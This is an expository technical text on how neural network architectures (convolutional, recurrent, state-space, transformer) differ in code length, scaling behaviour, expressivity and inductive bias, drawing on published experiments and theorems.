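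Bornschein and colleagues measured code lengths for several architectures on the same data, the labels of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. Without a model, these labels take about 8.8 million nats to encode. The last column below is the total code length minus the product of the final test loss and the number of photographs, which gives a rough estimate of the area above the final level.

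| Network | Code length (million nats) | Final test loss (nats per image) | Area (million nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 1.97 | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| VGG++ (convolutional) | 2.55 | 1.63 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 2.73 | 1.40 | 0.94 |

The transformer ended up predicting better than VGG++ but had a longer code because it learned more slowly. Its area is about twice as large. If both stayed at their final levels, the crossover formula would put the transformer ahead after about two million photographs. These figures depend on how the networks are trained. Tuning another convolutional network, ResNet-50, by hand instead of by random search shortened its code by 0.28 million nats, more than the difference between VGG++ and the transformer. VGG++ also used about six times as much computation. The gap in area is large enough that better tuning might not close it,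 but these results don't show that it is a fixed property of attention.

### Constants and exponents in learning curves

Over a wide range, loss curves for real data tend to follow a power law, in which the loss above some unavoidable minimum is A × n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples or the amount of computation. They rarely level off as neatly as in the example with 1,000 labels. If a new architecture changes only the constant A, it needs a fixed fraction of the old one's data to reach the same loss. If it changes the exponent α, its advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

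Even a change in the power law's constant matters for code lengths. Suppose two networks have the same minimum loss and an exponent of 0.3, but one has a constant of 1 nat and the other 2. The code length is the sum of the losses, so the second network's code is about 23,000 nats longer after a million examples and about 570,000 nats longer after a hundred million. The difference per example falls from 0.023 to 0.006 nats, but the total difference grows without limit for as long as the power law holds, whereas the invariance constant between two universal languages is fixed.

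The classic measurements suggested that architecture affects only the constant in the scaling law. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theories predicted. They varied with the kind of data, but for each kind a better architecture lowered the error at every data size without changing the exponent.

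More recent comparisons mostly plot loss against computation, and their results disagree. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The exponent relating loss to computation was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the estimated minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer changed the exponent much more than years of improvements to the transformer's components did.

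All these networks were small, with at most 29 million weights. The LSTM had a single layer. Its training passed error signals back over only 32 tokens, while the transformers trained on sequences of 128 tokens. A two-layer LSTM did worse, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that more thorough tuning could improve the LSTM's scaling.

A larger comparison, by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, found almost no difference in slope between a transformer and xLSTM, a recurrent successor to the LSTM that several of them had helped to develop. The version they used has a parallel state update like Mamba's, but they didn't train Mamba or any other state-space model for comparison. Their 672 training runs covered networks with 80 million to 7 billion weights. The exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer. They assumed no minimum loss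 in these fits, so the exponents aren't comparable with Gundlach's. At equal computation xLSTM had the lower loss throughout, probably because its recurrent step takes less computation than attention, so the same total can train a larger network.

Carrying a fixed-size state therefore doesn't by itself produce a flatter curve, at least on ordinary web text at these scales. Beck and colleagues' xLSTM and transformer have much in common, including many layers and a small fully connected network after each mixing step. The old single-layer LSTM has neither, and the lack of either could explain its flatter curve as well as its recurrence could.

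Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms, such as an error that falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, fix the exponents of current language models, and that architecture and data mainly affect the constants. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report changes in the exponents, the largest of which came from making the network deeper during training. One such network with 7.4 billion weights matched the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the computation. Liu and Gore allow for this, since they expect that other designs could fall outside their class. Their view is harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that a fairly small addition to a standard transformer, which normalizes an earlier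 block's output and feeds it in again, also raises the exponent somewhat.

The clearest cases of a changed exponent come from data whose structure matches the architecture. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reviews two. Cagnetta and colleagues found in 2025 that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on artificial languages whose nested structure suits small filters applied in layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found in 2026 that networks for predicting the forces between atoms scale differently when the architecture has the problem's physical symmetries built in. Ordinary text doesn't match a transformer or an xLSTM that closely, which may be why the two models' curves are nearly parallel.

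## What it costs one architecture to imitate another

The shortest programs for the same data in two universal programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed length can run one language's programs in the other. The difference between two networks' code lengths can keep growing with the amount of data. This result for programming languages, called the invariance theorem, would have an equivalent for networks if the weights of one architecture could store an interpreter for everything that another architecture computes.

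### A transformer that runs programs

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind about two-part codes for a network's weights and a dataset's labels. A prior determines how many bits each setting of the weights takes. They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest message exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This requires that every computable function have a setting of the weights that computes it and takes no more bits than the function's Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant.

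No single transformer can compute every function, since it has a fixed number of layers and can read only a limited number of tokens. Shaw and colleagues therefore use a family of transformer encoders, networks in which every token can attend to every other. Each member emulates a universal Turing machine for a limited number of steps on a limited number of memory cells. More steps need more layers, and more cells need more tokens. The program is a series of extra tokens placed before the input. The adjustable numbers in these tokens encode the program's bits, while the network's other weights act as the interpreter.

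The prior encodes weights that hold a program z in |z| bits, the length of the program, and excludes weights that hold no program. Each transformer's shortest message is then at most a constant longer than the shortest that any program could achieve within the same time and memory limits. As those limits grow, the message length approaches that of a universal code, again up to a constant. If a convolutional network compresses some labels very well, a large enough transformer in the family can match it with a program that implements convolution. The message has to include that implementation only once, however large the dataset.

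Shaw and colleagues concede that this guarantees little in practice. The constant becomes negligible only for complex datasets, and real datasets and transformers are finite. Emulating a Turing machine step by step is also inefficient because it wastes a transformer's ability to do arithmetic on many tokens in parallel.

The bound also depends on where the network stores the program. If the program is stored in wider fully connected layers instead of extra tokens, both the number of weights and the bound on the description grow with the square of the program's length. If each layer has its own weights, as in most transformers, a plain encoding of them also grows with the number of layers, and hence with the running time. These are upper bounds, so a different encoding might be shorter, but Shaw and colleagues found that standard ways of compressing such layers don't help with their construction.

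The guarantee also covers only the shortest message, which training may not find. To test whether it does, they replaced the artificial prior with one that ordinary training can work with. The new prior gives weights shorter descriptions when their values cluster around a few numbers, and they proved that it provides the same kind of guarantee. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. When they started from weights that a compiler had produced from a hand-written program, the network took about 870 bits to describe and got every test string right, including strings unlike those in training. When they started from random weights and trained for the same objective, the network took 2.8 million bits to describe. It got every training string right but only 60.4% of the unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

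The 870-bit solution clearly scores better on the objective, but the optimizer didn't reach it from a random start and ended with a description about 3,200 times as long. A network's description language includes its training procedure, so this difference is part of the cost of imitation, even though the theorem doesn't account for it.

### Copying a thousand tokens

Engineers usually fix a network's size before training it. Such a network can't run an interpreter for arbitrary programs, because the interpreter has to store the program and its working memory, and both can outgrow the network. Imitating another architecture may then take more resources as the input grows.

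Copying is the simplest example. Suppose a text consists of 1,000 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by the same 1,000 tokens. Each token in the first half carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits, for a total of about 15,600 bits. When a recurrent network reaches the middle, its state contains everything it retains about the first half. If two different sequences lead to the same state, the network will continue both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. A state of 10,000 bits can store at most 640 of the tokens.

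Because of this shortage, a network with a state of b bits needs at least 15,600 − b bits on average to encode the second half, or 5,600 bits if b is 10,000. For a thousand such texts, the second halves would take at least 5.6 million bits more than a perfect copier needs. No interpreter of fixed length can offset these extra bits, because they recur with every text.

A larger state solves the problem for texts of this length. In principle, 976 numbers of 16 bits each are enough, and a million such numbers could hold about a million random tokens. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, so the same state can hold more of it. But with any fixed state, exact copying fails at some length.

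A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text while its weights stay the same. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) describes how trained transformers use this record. An attention layer contains several heads, each computing its own weighted average of the tokens. A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the one before it. A head in a later layer uses this information to find an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. On the random text this would sometimes copy the wrong token, since a thousand draws from 50,000 tokens contain about ten pairs of identical tokens. A reliable copier would need to match two or more successive tokens, or use their positions.

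Gonon and colleagues tested retrieval with sequences of random vectors. The last vector in each sequence correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the network had to output the vector that followed that earlier one. Transformers solved the task reliably, while state-space models and other networks without attention did much worse with similar resources. However, networks without attention do well on several older recall tests, partly because their designers had those tests in mind.

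### Separations in both directions

Recurrent networks sometimes have the advantage. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove advantages for each architecture on variants of one prediction problem. A network sees a stream of random vectors and responses and has to predict the next response. Each response is a weighted sum of the entries of some earlier vector, plus noise, with unknown, fixed weights. The network's regret is its squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor, added up over all T steps. The average avoidable error per step shrinks towards zero if regret is proportional to √T, but not if it is proportional to T.

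In one variant, each response depends on the vector K steps earlier. A single-layer state-space model can achieve √T regret with a state as long as one input vector, plus a short convolution that spans the delay. Attention with any fixed number of layers needs a context window that grows at least as fast as √T. It uses the window both to reach back K steps and to average old evidence, whereas the state-space model accumulates the evidence in its state and can discard the original tokens. The state-space model therefore needs less memory when the delay is short compared with √T. In a related experiment with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2, a recent state-space model.

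Attention has the advantage when content determines which earlier token is relevant. In this variant, each vector comes with one of R keys, and the next response depends on the latest vector with the same key. Attention can compare the key with those of all the stored tokens, and the width it needs grows only with log R. A state-space model has to keep the candidates distinct in its state, whose size must grow at least in proportion to R/log R. Going from a thousand keys to a million doubles log R but multiplies R/log R by about 500. When Arda and colleagues increased the number of keys from 8 to 128, the width transformers needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply.

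The advantage comes from softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights and lets one high score dominate. Linear attention, which omits softmax to reduce computation, has regret proportional to T on this task at any width and fixed depth. The theorem for state-space models is somewhat narrower than the experiment, because it covers models in which only the first layer adjusts its memory update to the input. The mathematical versions of both architectures also leave out the small fully connected networks between layers.

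Even when two architectures can express the same solution, one may learn it much more easily. Another test used two tasks. The best predictor weighted past evidence evenly in the first and with an exponential decay in the second. A one-layer Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret on the first task, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the second. Both gaps largely closed when the researchers started each network from weights biased towards the solution it usually missed, so much of the difficulty, as with parity, lay in training from a random start.

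### Convolution written as attention

An attention layer needs only nine heads to imitate a convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 filter. If each pixel of an image is a token, a head can put all its weight on the pixel at a fixed offset, such as one step to the left, whatever the image contains. Nine heads can therefore fetch the nine pixels of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Each head multiplies the pixel it fetches by its own weight matrix, and the sum of the results is exactly what the convolutional layer computes. Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier, Andreas Loukas and Martin Jaggi proved in 2020 that attention layers with enough heads and suitable position embeddings can express any convolutional layer.

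The number of heads depends on the size of the filter, not the image, so this imitation adds a fixed number of bits, much like an interpreter. It takes much more computation than a convolutional layer, which uses only the neighbouring pixels. For a 32-by-32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, each head computes a weight for every pair of pixels, over a million in all, although only about a thousand of these weights matter.

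### Structure for an observer with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it treats a convolutional layer and its slow imitation as equally good if their programs are equally long. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity to take time into account. They fix a universal machine and a time limit T, and consider all programs that can both generate random samples of the data and compute the probability of any given sample within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimizes

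|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its probabilities. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to an observer with that much time.

The time limit can change how much of a string counts as entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the generator and the seed together make a short program that prints it. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed to find which strings are possible, and would count only about as many bits of entropy as the seed has. For an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the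 seed's length), nearly every bit counts as entropy, and the epiplexity is almost zero because there is nothing that observer can learn.

Epiplexity also depends on the machine, and more sensitively than Kolmogorov complexity does. A program that fits the time limit on one machine may exceed it on another, because interpreters take extra steps. Even without this slowdown, the invariance theorem would limit the change only in the sum of the two terms. In the earlier example, a simple pattern took 200 bits to learn and a more accurate one took 2,000, and their totals were equal at 18,000 examples. The definition breaks ties in favour of the shorter program, so the epiplexity there is 200 bits. In a language where only the simple pattern takes one more bit, the epiplexity rises to 2,000 bits while the total stays the same.

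In practice nobody can search all the programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their training. They also mention a version of the definition that admits only models a given optimizer can reach with a given architecture, so that the observer is that network and its training procedure.

Their experiment with cellular automata illustrates how much this matters. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models soon learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, so its measured structure and randomness were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its measured information was almost all entropy. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and epiplexity was high.

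Finzi and colleagues attribute the result for rule 30 to the observer's limited computation. But a short program can calculate the outcome exactly with about 3,000 cell updates, far less computation than the language models used. If the time limit is set to what the models used, rule 30 should by definition have almost no entropy and very little epiplexity. The measured entropy therefore reflects what transformers can learn. They probably struggle to learn rule 30 because so many successive updates are hard to fit into a fixed number of layers. In a separate test with only 8 updates, a transformer did learn to predict rule 30.

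### What the impossibility results assume

The copying bound follows from a counting argument and assumes only that the state has a finite number of bits. Arda and colleagues' bounds hold even without that assumption. Neither result relies on an unproved conjecture about computation, but the result on pseudorandom strings does. It requires pseudorandom generators, which exist only if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

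Running time also limits imitation. Attention's computation grows as the square of the number of tokens n, while a state-space model's grows in proportion to n. If every way of computing attention takes nearly n² steps, no substantially faster architecture can reproduce it in general. Earlier papers derived these lower bounds by assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

That hypothesis and the plain Exponential Time Hypothesis are about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with k variables each. The plain version holds that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero, and the strong version holds that the time needed for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k increases. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm that, for any fixed k, has a running time whose exponent is a shrinking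 fraction of n as n grows. Results derived from the hypotheses have lost that support, but they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The bounds on attention can still be based on a conjecture about the orthogonal vectors problem, which *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes is used in their proofs. The problem is to decide whether two collections of n lists of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one list from each, that never has a 1 in the same place. The conjecture is that this takes nearly n² steps even for lists whose length is a fixed multiple of log n. If so, attention also takes nearly n² steps, at least when the length of its vectors grows with n. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the conjecture is open and that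 the new algorithms aren't known to break it. He also proves a version for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, which is some evidence for the conjecture. But the strong hypothesis no longer supports it, and another well-known conjecture about a nearly quadratic running time, for finding three numbers that sum to zero, was also refuted in October.

One-way functions are safer, because breaking them would take a polynomial-time algorithm and the new one is much slower. It also doesn't help at practical input sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster of its two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The bounds on attention likewise concern very large n, so they don't determine the text length at which a faster imitation would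 begin to fail.

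## What convolution makes cheap to describe

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Each unit receives input from only a small neighbourhood of the image (locality), and units at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). For example, a layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image into 16 maps of the same size takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs 16,384. The table gives the number of weights in this layer, ignoring small corrections at the image's edges.

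| Layer | Weights per unit | Separate weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected (3-by-3 neighbourhoods, no sharing) | 27 | 442,368 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 432 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides it by another 1,024. At 32 bits per weight, the fully connected layer takes 1.6 billion bits, more than all the photographs in CIFAR-10, while the convolutional layer takes fewer than 14,000 bits.

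The fully connected layer can compute whatever the convolutional one does if all but 442,368 of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the same 432 values. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) bounds the length of a description of such weights by counting the bits for the distinct values and the bits for the pattern that assigns them to connections. Listing the pattern one connection at a time takes about 34 bits for each nonzero weight, or 15 million bits here. Because the repetition is regular, a programmer could specify the same pattern in a few lines of code. The descriptions of the two layers in a universal language therefore differ in length by only a small constant, but ordinary training of a fully connected network has no equivalent of those few lines.

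### The pixel-permutation argument

Let x be the list of an image's pixel values and Px the same list after a fixed shuffle P. In a fully connected network, the order of the pixels matters only in the first layer, which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W. For every such network there is a partner with the weights WP⁻¹, which are the same weights with their columns rearranged. Since

(WP⁻¹)(Px) = Wx,

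the partner's output for each shuffled image is exactly the original network's output for the unshuffled one.

If the starting weights are independent draws from a single distribution, the partner is as likely a starting point as the original. Training preserves the match because the adjustment to a first-layer weight depends on the pixel value it multiplies and the error signal from the later layers, and both are the same for the two partners. After any number of training steps, the predictions for shuffled images therefore have the same probability distribution as the predictions for the originals, so each term of the prequential code length, and hence the total, has the same average in both cases.

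Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this symmetry for networks of any depth and width. With ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights, the symmetry covers every rotation of the pixel list, treated as a point in high-dimensional space. With Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's steps separately, it covers only reorderings and sign changes, which is still enough for a shuffle. The argument fails if training uses the image's layout, for instance by cropping or shifting images after the shuffle.

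The equality holds on average over random starts, but single runs can differ. After the shuffle, Ivan's fully connected network was 6.9 percentage points less accurate on birds and 4 points more accurate on frogs, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

A convolutional network usually has no such partner. To do the same work on shuffled images, a filter would have to gather its nine pixels from scattered places, in a different arrangement at each position, and a shared 3-by-3 filter can't do that. The code gets longer because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are related and the shuffle separates them. The lack of a partner isn't enough by itself, since if photographs already came with their pixels in a random order, a second random shuffle would make no difference on average. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) measured the effect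 of this structure with two-part codes. A convolutional network gave a shorter description of the CIFAR-10 training labels than a fully connected network with the same number of weights (500,000), and shuffling the pixels removed its advantage in generalization.

Bornschein and colleagues' convolutional code for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels took about 32,000 bits. On shuffled photographs, a network like Ivan's, which is right 57% of the time, might need roughly 1.5 bits per label, or 75,000 bits in total. Sending the list that reverses the shuffle and then using the original code would take only about 41,000 bits, plus a few lines of program code. Most of the increase therefore comes from the network's description language, which has no short way to express reversing the shuffle first.

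### Gaps in the number of examples

Li and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can need many more examples than a convolutional one. In one task, the input is a list of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on whether the first half or the second has the larger sum of squares. Rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so a fully connected network that can learn this task can learn every rotated version equally well. Specifying a rotation takes on the order of d² numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the network needs on the order of d² examples. The number of examples a suitable convolutional network needs doesn't grow with d.

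That convolutional network squares its inputs and averages each half, which leaves only four numbers to learn. It was designed to fit the answer, so the result mainly shows how large the gap between architectures can be. In a related task, predicting a weighted sum of squares of 3,072 inputs, a fully connected network needs at least 4.25 million examples to reduce its squared error to a tenth of the error from always predicting zero, while a convolutional network needs at most 3,072.

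In another of their tasks, which is closer to vision, a strip of d pixels is black except for two white pixels, and the network has to tell whether these are side by side or have one pixel between them. Pixels that are black in every training example are interchangeable to a fully connected network, so it has no basis for judging a new pair among them. It needs at least d/10 examples to reach an error of 25%, or 308 for a strip of 3,072 pixels. A convolutional network can reuse a filter learned at one place everywhere else. If training finds a filter that fits the examples, twelve examples are enough for perfect accuracy with 99.9% probability, however long the strip is.

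### Locality and sharing separately

These proofs compare convolution as a whole with full connection. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) listed the separate contributions of locality and weight sharing as an open question. Mori and Weber (2026) answer it exactly for a simplified case in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*. A small convolutional network, the teacher, generates the labels, and two student networks learn from them. Each input has P positions with D numbers at each. One student uses the same filter at every position, and the other is locally connected, with a separate filter for each position.

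If the positions are statistically independent and D is large, the two students go through the same sequence of errors, but the locally connected one needs exactly P times as many examples, because each example corrects the shared filter P times and each separate filter once. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, squared error is a code length, up to constants, so the area between the learning curve and its final level estimates the bits needed to describe the learned rule. That area is therefore P times as large without sharing.

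Locality also reduces the number of examples a convolutional student needs. That number is proportional to D if the student's filter is the same size as the teacher's, and to D log D if it is larger. A larger filter can hold the correct one in several shifted positions, and it takes the student a while to settle on one. Favero and colleagues found in 2021 that, for a simpler class of learners called kernel methods, locality changes the exponent of the learning curve but sharing doesn't. If that holds for networks too, the benefit of locality grows with the amount of data, while sharing reduces the data needed by a fixed proportion.

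Photographs have correlations between positions, and these can reverse the advantage of sharing a filter. A shared filter makes similar errors at similar positions, and these add up, while the errors of separate filters partly cancel. With noisy labels and the same small learning rate (the size of each training step), the convolutional student ends up with the larger error. For four positions with a correlation of 0.5 and the teacher's weights at the scale used in most of the experiments, Mori and Weber's formula gives an error about 2.3 times as large as with separate filters. When they tuned the learning rate for each student, separate filters did better in short training runs with strong correlations, and the shared filter did better in long ones. However, their model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, while in photographs the correlation weakens with distance.

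Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that locality matters more than weight sharing for photographs. Neyshabur trained a network with a single convolutional layer to 87.1% accuracy. The network reached 85.9% without weight sharing and 78.6% with full connections. A deeper network reached 89.8%, 86.1% and 63.6% in the same three versions. The training data included altered copies of the photographs, and the alterations included shifts and rotations. This probably helped the locally connected networks learn similar filters at different positions, so the experiment may understate the value of sharing.

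Neyshabur then tried to get a fully connected network to learn local connections on its own. His method penalises nonzero weights and sets any weight that falls below a threshold to zero. This roughly penalises description length, since each remaining weight needs bits for its value and location. The method raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy from 78.6% to 85.2%. Most of the first-layer weights became zero, leaving fewer nonzero weights than the locally connected version has, and those that remained were concentrated in small neighbourhoods. The filters skipped some pixels within these neighbourhoods, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information.

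The penalty treats all pixels alike, so the permutation argument still applies. If the altered copies are made before the shuffle, the same method should work equally well on shuffled photographs, and its filters should connect pixels that were neighbours before the shuffle. A learner without built-in geometry can therefore find local structure in photographs. This took 4,000 passes through the data and a network with 256 million weights, though the altered copies also supplied some knowledge of geometry.

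### Untrained networks as image priors

A convolutional network can reproduce photographs more easily than noise, even if it has never been trained on photographs. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) gave a network a fixed random input and adjusted its two million weights, which started at random values, until its output reproduced one target image. The network reproduced a natural photograph quickly, with or without some added noise, but took much longer to reproduce pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled.

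This difference in speed is useful for removing noise. If training on a noisy photograph stops early, the network has reproduced most of the picture but little of the noise. In tests by Ulyanov and colleagues on nine standard images, this method scored 31.0 decibels (higher is better) after averaging several outputs, and a leading hand-designed method scored 31.4. When enlarging small images fourfold, their network scored 29.9 on one test set without training on other photographs. Ordinary interpolation scored 28.4, and a network trained on many photographs scored 32.1.

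*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves that a simplified network of this kind removes noise when training is stopped early. The network's only trainable filters each cover a single pixel, so its bias toward natural images must come from its fixed wiring.

The number of training steps is related to code length, though not the same thing. Weights that are still close to a random start known to both sender and receiver can take few bits to describe. The shuffled photograph is weaker evidence than the shuffled CIFAR-10 collection, because a single shuffled photograph can be much more complex than the original in any description language. Listing a truly random shuffle of one 512 by 512 pixel image takes about 4.3 million bits, over two thirds of the size of the raw image. In CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs share one short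 list.

### Convolutional networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues argue that architectures share a preference for simple rules, and that this preference matters more than their specialised design. Their best evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on tables arranged as images, such as records of airline delays. They restricted the weights of these nine-layer networks to their random starting values plus a combination of 250 to 2,000 fixed random directions, so only the coefficients need to be stored, rounded and compressed.

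A short description of the network then limits its error on new rows. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the description in bits and n is the number of training rows. A network described in 5,000 bits and trained on 50,000 rows, for example, has an error on new rows within 19 percentage points of its training error, with 99% confidence. For the convolutional networks, the guaranteed error was close to the error actually measured on new rows, so their learned rules must have been short. The measurements of compressed label sizes came from other pairings, with fully connected networks for tables and convolutional networks for images.

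These results show that convolution doesn't prevent a network from finding simple rules in data without spatial structure. But we can't tell whether convolution lengthens the code for such data, because the comparison is with the measured error and not with a fully connected network's code for the same table. Tables are also a mild test of locality, since one with 25 numerical columns becomes an image of 5 by 5 pixels, and two layers of 3-by-3 filters cover all of it.

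Shuffled photographs are a harder test, and they show roughly how much a convolutional network depends on pixel order. Ivan's network kept 47 of its 79 points above guessing when the pixels were shuffled, so more than half of what it learned did not depend on their original order. The other 32 points depended on the match between its filters and the image layout. The two versions of the network made similar mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs.

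The shared preference for simplicity also depends on design choices. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied fully connected networks on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. With one common type of unit, widening the spread of the starting weights weakened this preference, and the trained networks did markedly worse on simple targets. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, untrained language models were only slightly biased towards repetition. Their outputs averaged 98.0 on a measure of how long a sequence runs before it repeats, compared with 98.4 for random sequences and between 46 and 61 for trained models.

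Goldblum and colleagues also reply that an architecture takes few bits to describe. They cite a strong vision network that fits in 280 characters of code, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character. A sender who chooses the best architecture for each dataset adds only that much to the message. For shuffled photographs, the sender could also add the list that reverses the shuffle. Compression then depends little on architecture for anyone who can search through such combinations, but training a single network doesn't perform that search.

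## How recurrent, attention and convolutional networks read the same sequences

Suppose a network is trained on a single example, in which the input is 40 a's and the correct output is 40 b's. Given 45 a's, it might write 45 b's if it has learned "write one b for each a", or 40 if it has learned "always write 40 b's". Both rules fit the example equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture and training rather than on the data.

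Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, built four tasks of this kind and used prequential coding to measure how simple each rule is for a given network. They trained the network on the original examples and then measured the code length of each rule's answers to new inputs, starting afresh for the second rule. A rule's answers need almost no bits if the network already follows that rule, and the code can still be fairly short if the network learns it quickly.

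Each network had an encoder, which read the input, and a decoder, which wrote the answer one symbol at a time. Kharitonov and Chaabouni built both parts from LSTMs, from convolutional layers with filters three symbols wide, or from transformer layers, with a single layer in each part. The convolutional network also used attention to pass information from the encoder to the decoder, and the LSTM came in versions with and without attention. The researchers trained each network 100 times from different random starts.

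### Code lengths for rival rules

The counting task uses a's and b's. In the arithmetic task, the single example has twice as many b's as a's. If 10 a's become 20 b's, the rule could be to double the number, add ten, or always write 20 b's. For 12 a's, these rules give 24, 22 and 20 b's.

In another task, the network must output the middle symbol of a string such as aaaabaaaa. The answer, b, is also the fifth symbol, but in a shorter string such as aabaa, the middle symbol is b and the fifth is a. Linguists call the rule of picking the middle symbol hierarchical, because it depends on how the string is nested, and the rule of picking the fifth symbol linear.

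The last task tests composition. Each of 40 input symbols has its own output symbol, and "thrice" before an input symbol means the network should write the output three times. Training covers all 40 symbols alone but only 36 of them with "thrice". For the other four, the network can apply "thrice" as it did in training, or ignore it and write the output once, as it memorised for the symbol alone.

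The table gives average code lengths in nats. The example in the counting task had forty a's, and the one in the arithmetic task had twenty.

| Network | Count / memorise | Double / memorise | Middle / fifth symbol | Triple / single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0.01 / 97.51 | 0.31 / 57.32 | 31.04 / 61.84 | 42.65 / 38.55 |
| LSTM with attention | 7.84 / 121.48 | 1.40 / 58.84 | 26.32 / 57.20 | 62.34 / 70.92 |
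| Convolutional | 660.73 / 0.02 | 346.19 / 0.00 | 202.64 / 0.00 | 1.44 / 49.92 |
| Transformer | 116.34 / 11.10 | 50.64 / 3.50 | 4.84 / 35.04 | 147.83 / 6.36 |

In every column, which rule is simpler depends on the network. All 100 LSTMs without attention counted perfectly after seeing one example, while over 90% of the convolutional networks and transformers wrote forty b's whatever the input. Only the LSTM with attention has a shorter code for the more general rule than for the other rule in all four columns. The transformer memorised in the arithmetic task but found the middle symbol. The convolutional network was the best at tripling but always chose the fifth symbol.

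The rules for counting and memorising are almost equally long in a programming language. In Python, the counting rule is `'b'*len(x)` and the memorising rule is `'b'*40`, which is four characters, or 32 bits, shorter. Counting is 97.5 nats shorter than memorising under the code of the LSTM without attention, but 660.7 nats longer under the convolutional network's code, a difference of about 758 nats, or 1,090 bits, between the two networks. Much of this probably reflects overconfidence, since a network trained on one example can give almost no probability to any other answer. The direction of each gap is therefore more informative than its size.

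The LSTM's preference also depends on the length of the example. After an example with 10 a's instead of 40, the LSTM without attention needed 48.7 nats for memorising and 88.3 for counting. In the arithmetic task, 95% of these LSTMs added ten after an example with 10 a's, and 94% doubled after an example with 20. We therefore can't describe the LSTM's bias as a preference for any one of these rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest this happens because LSTMs avoid adding very large numbers.

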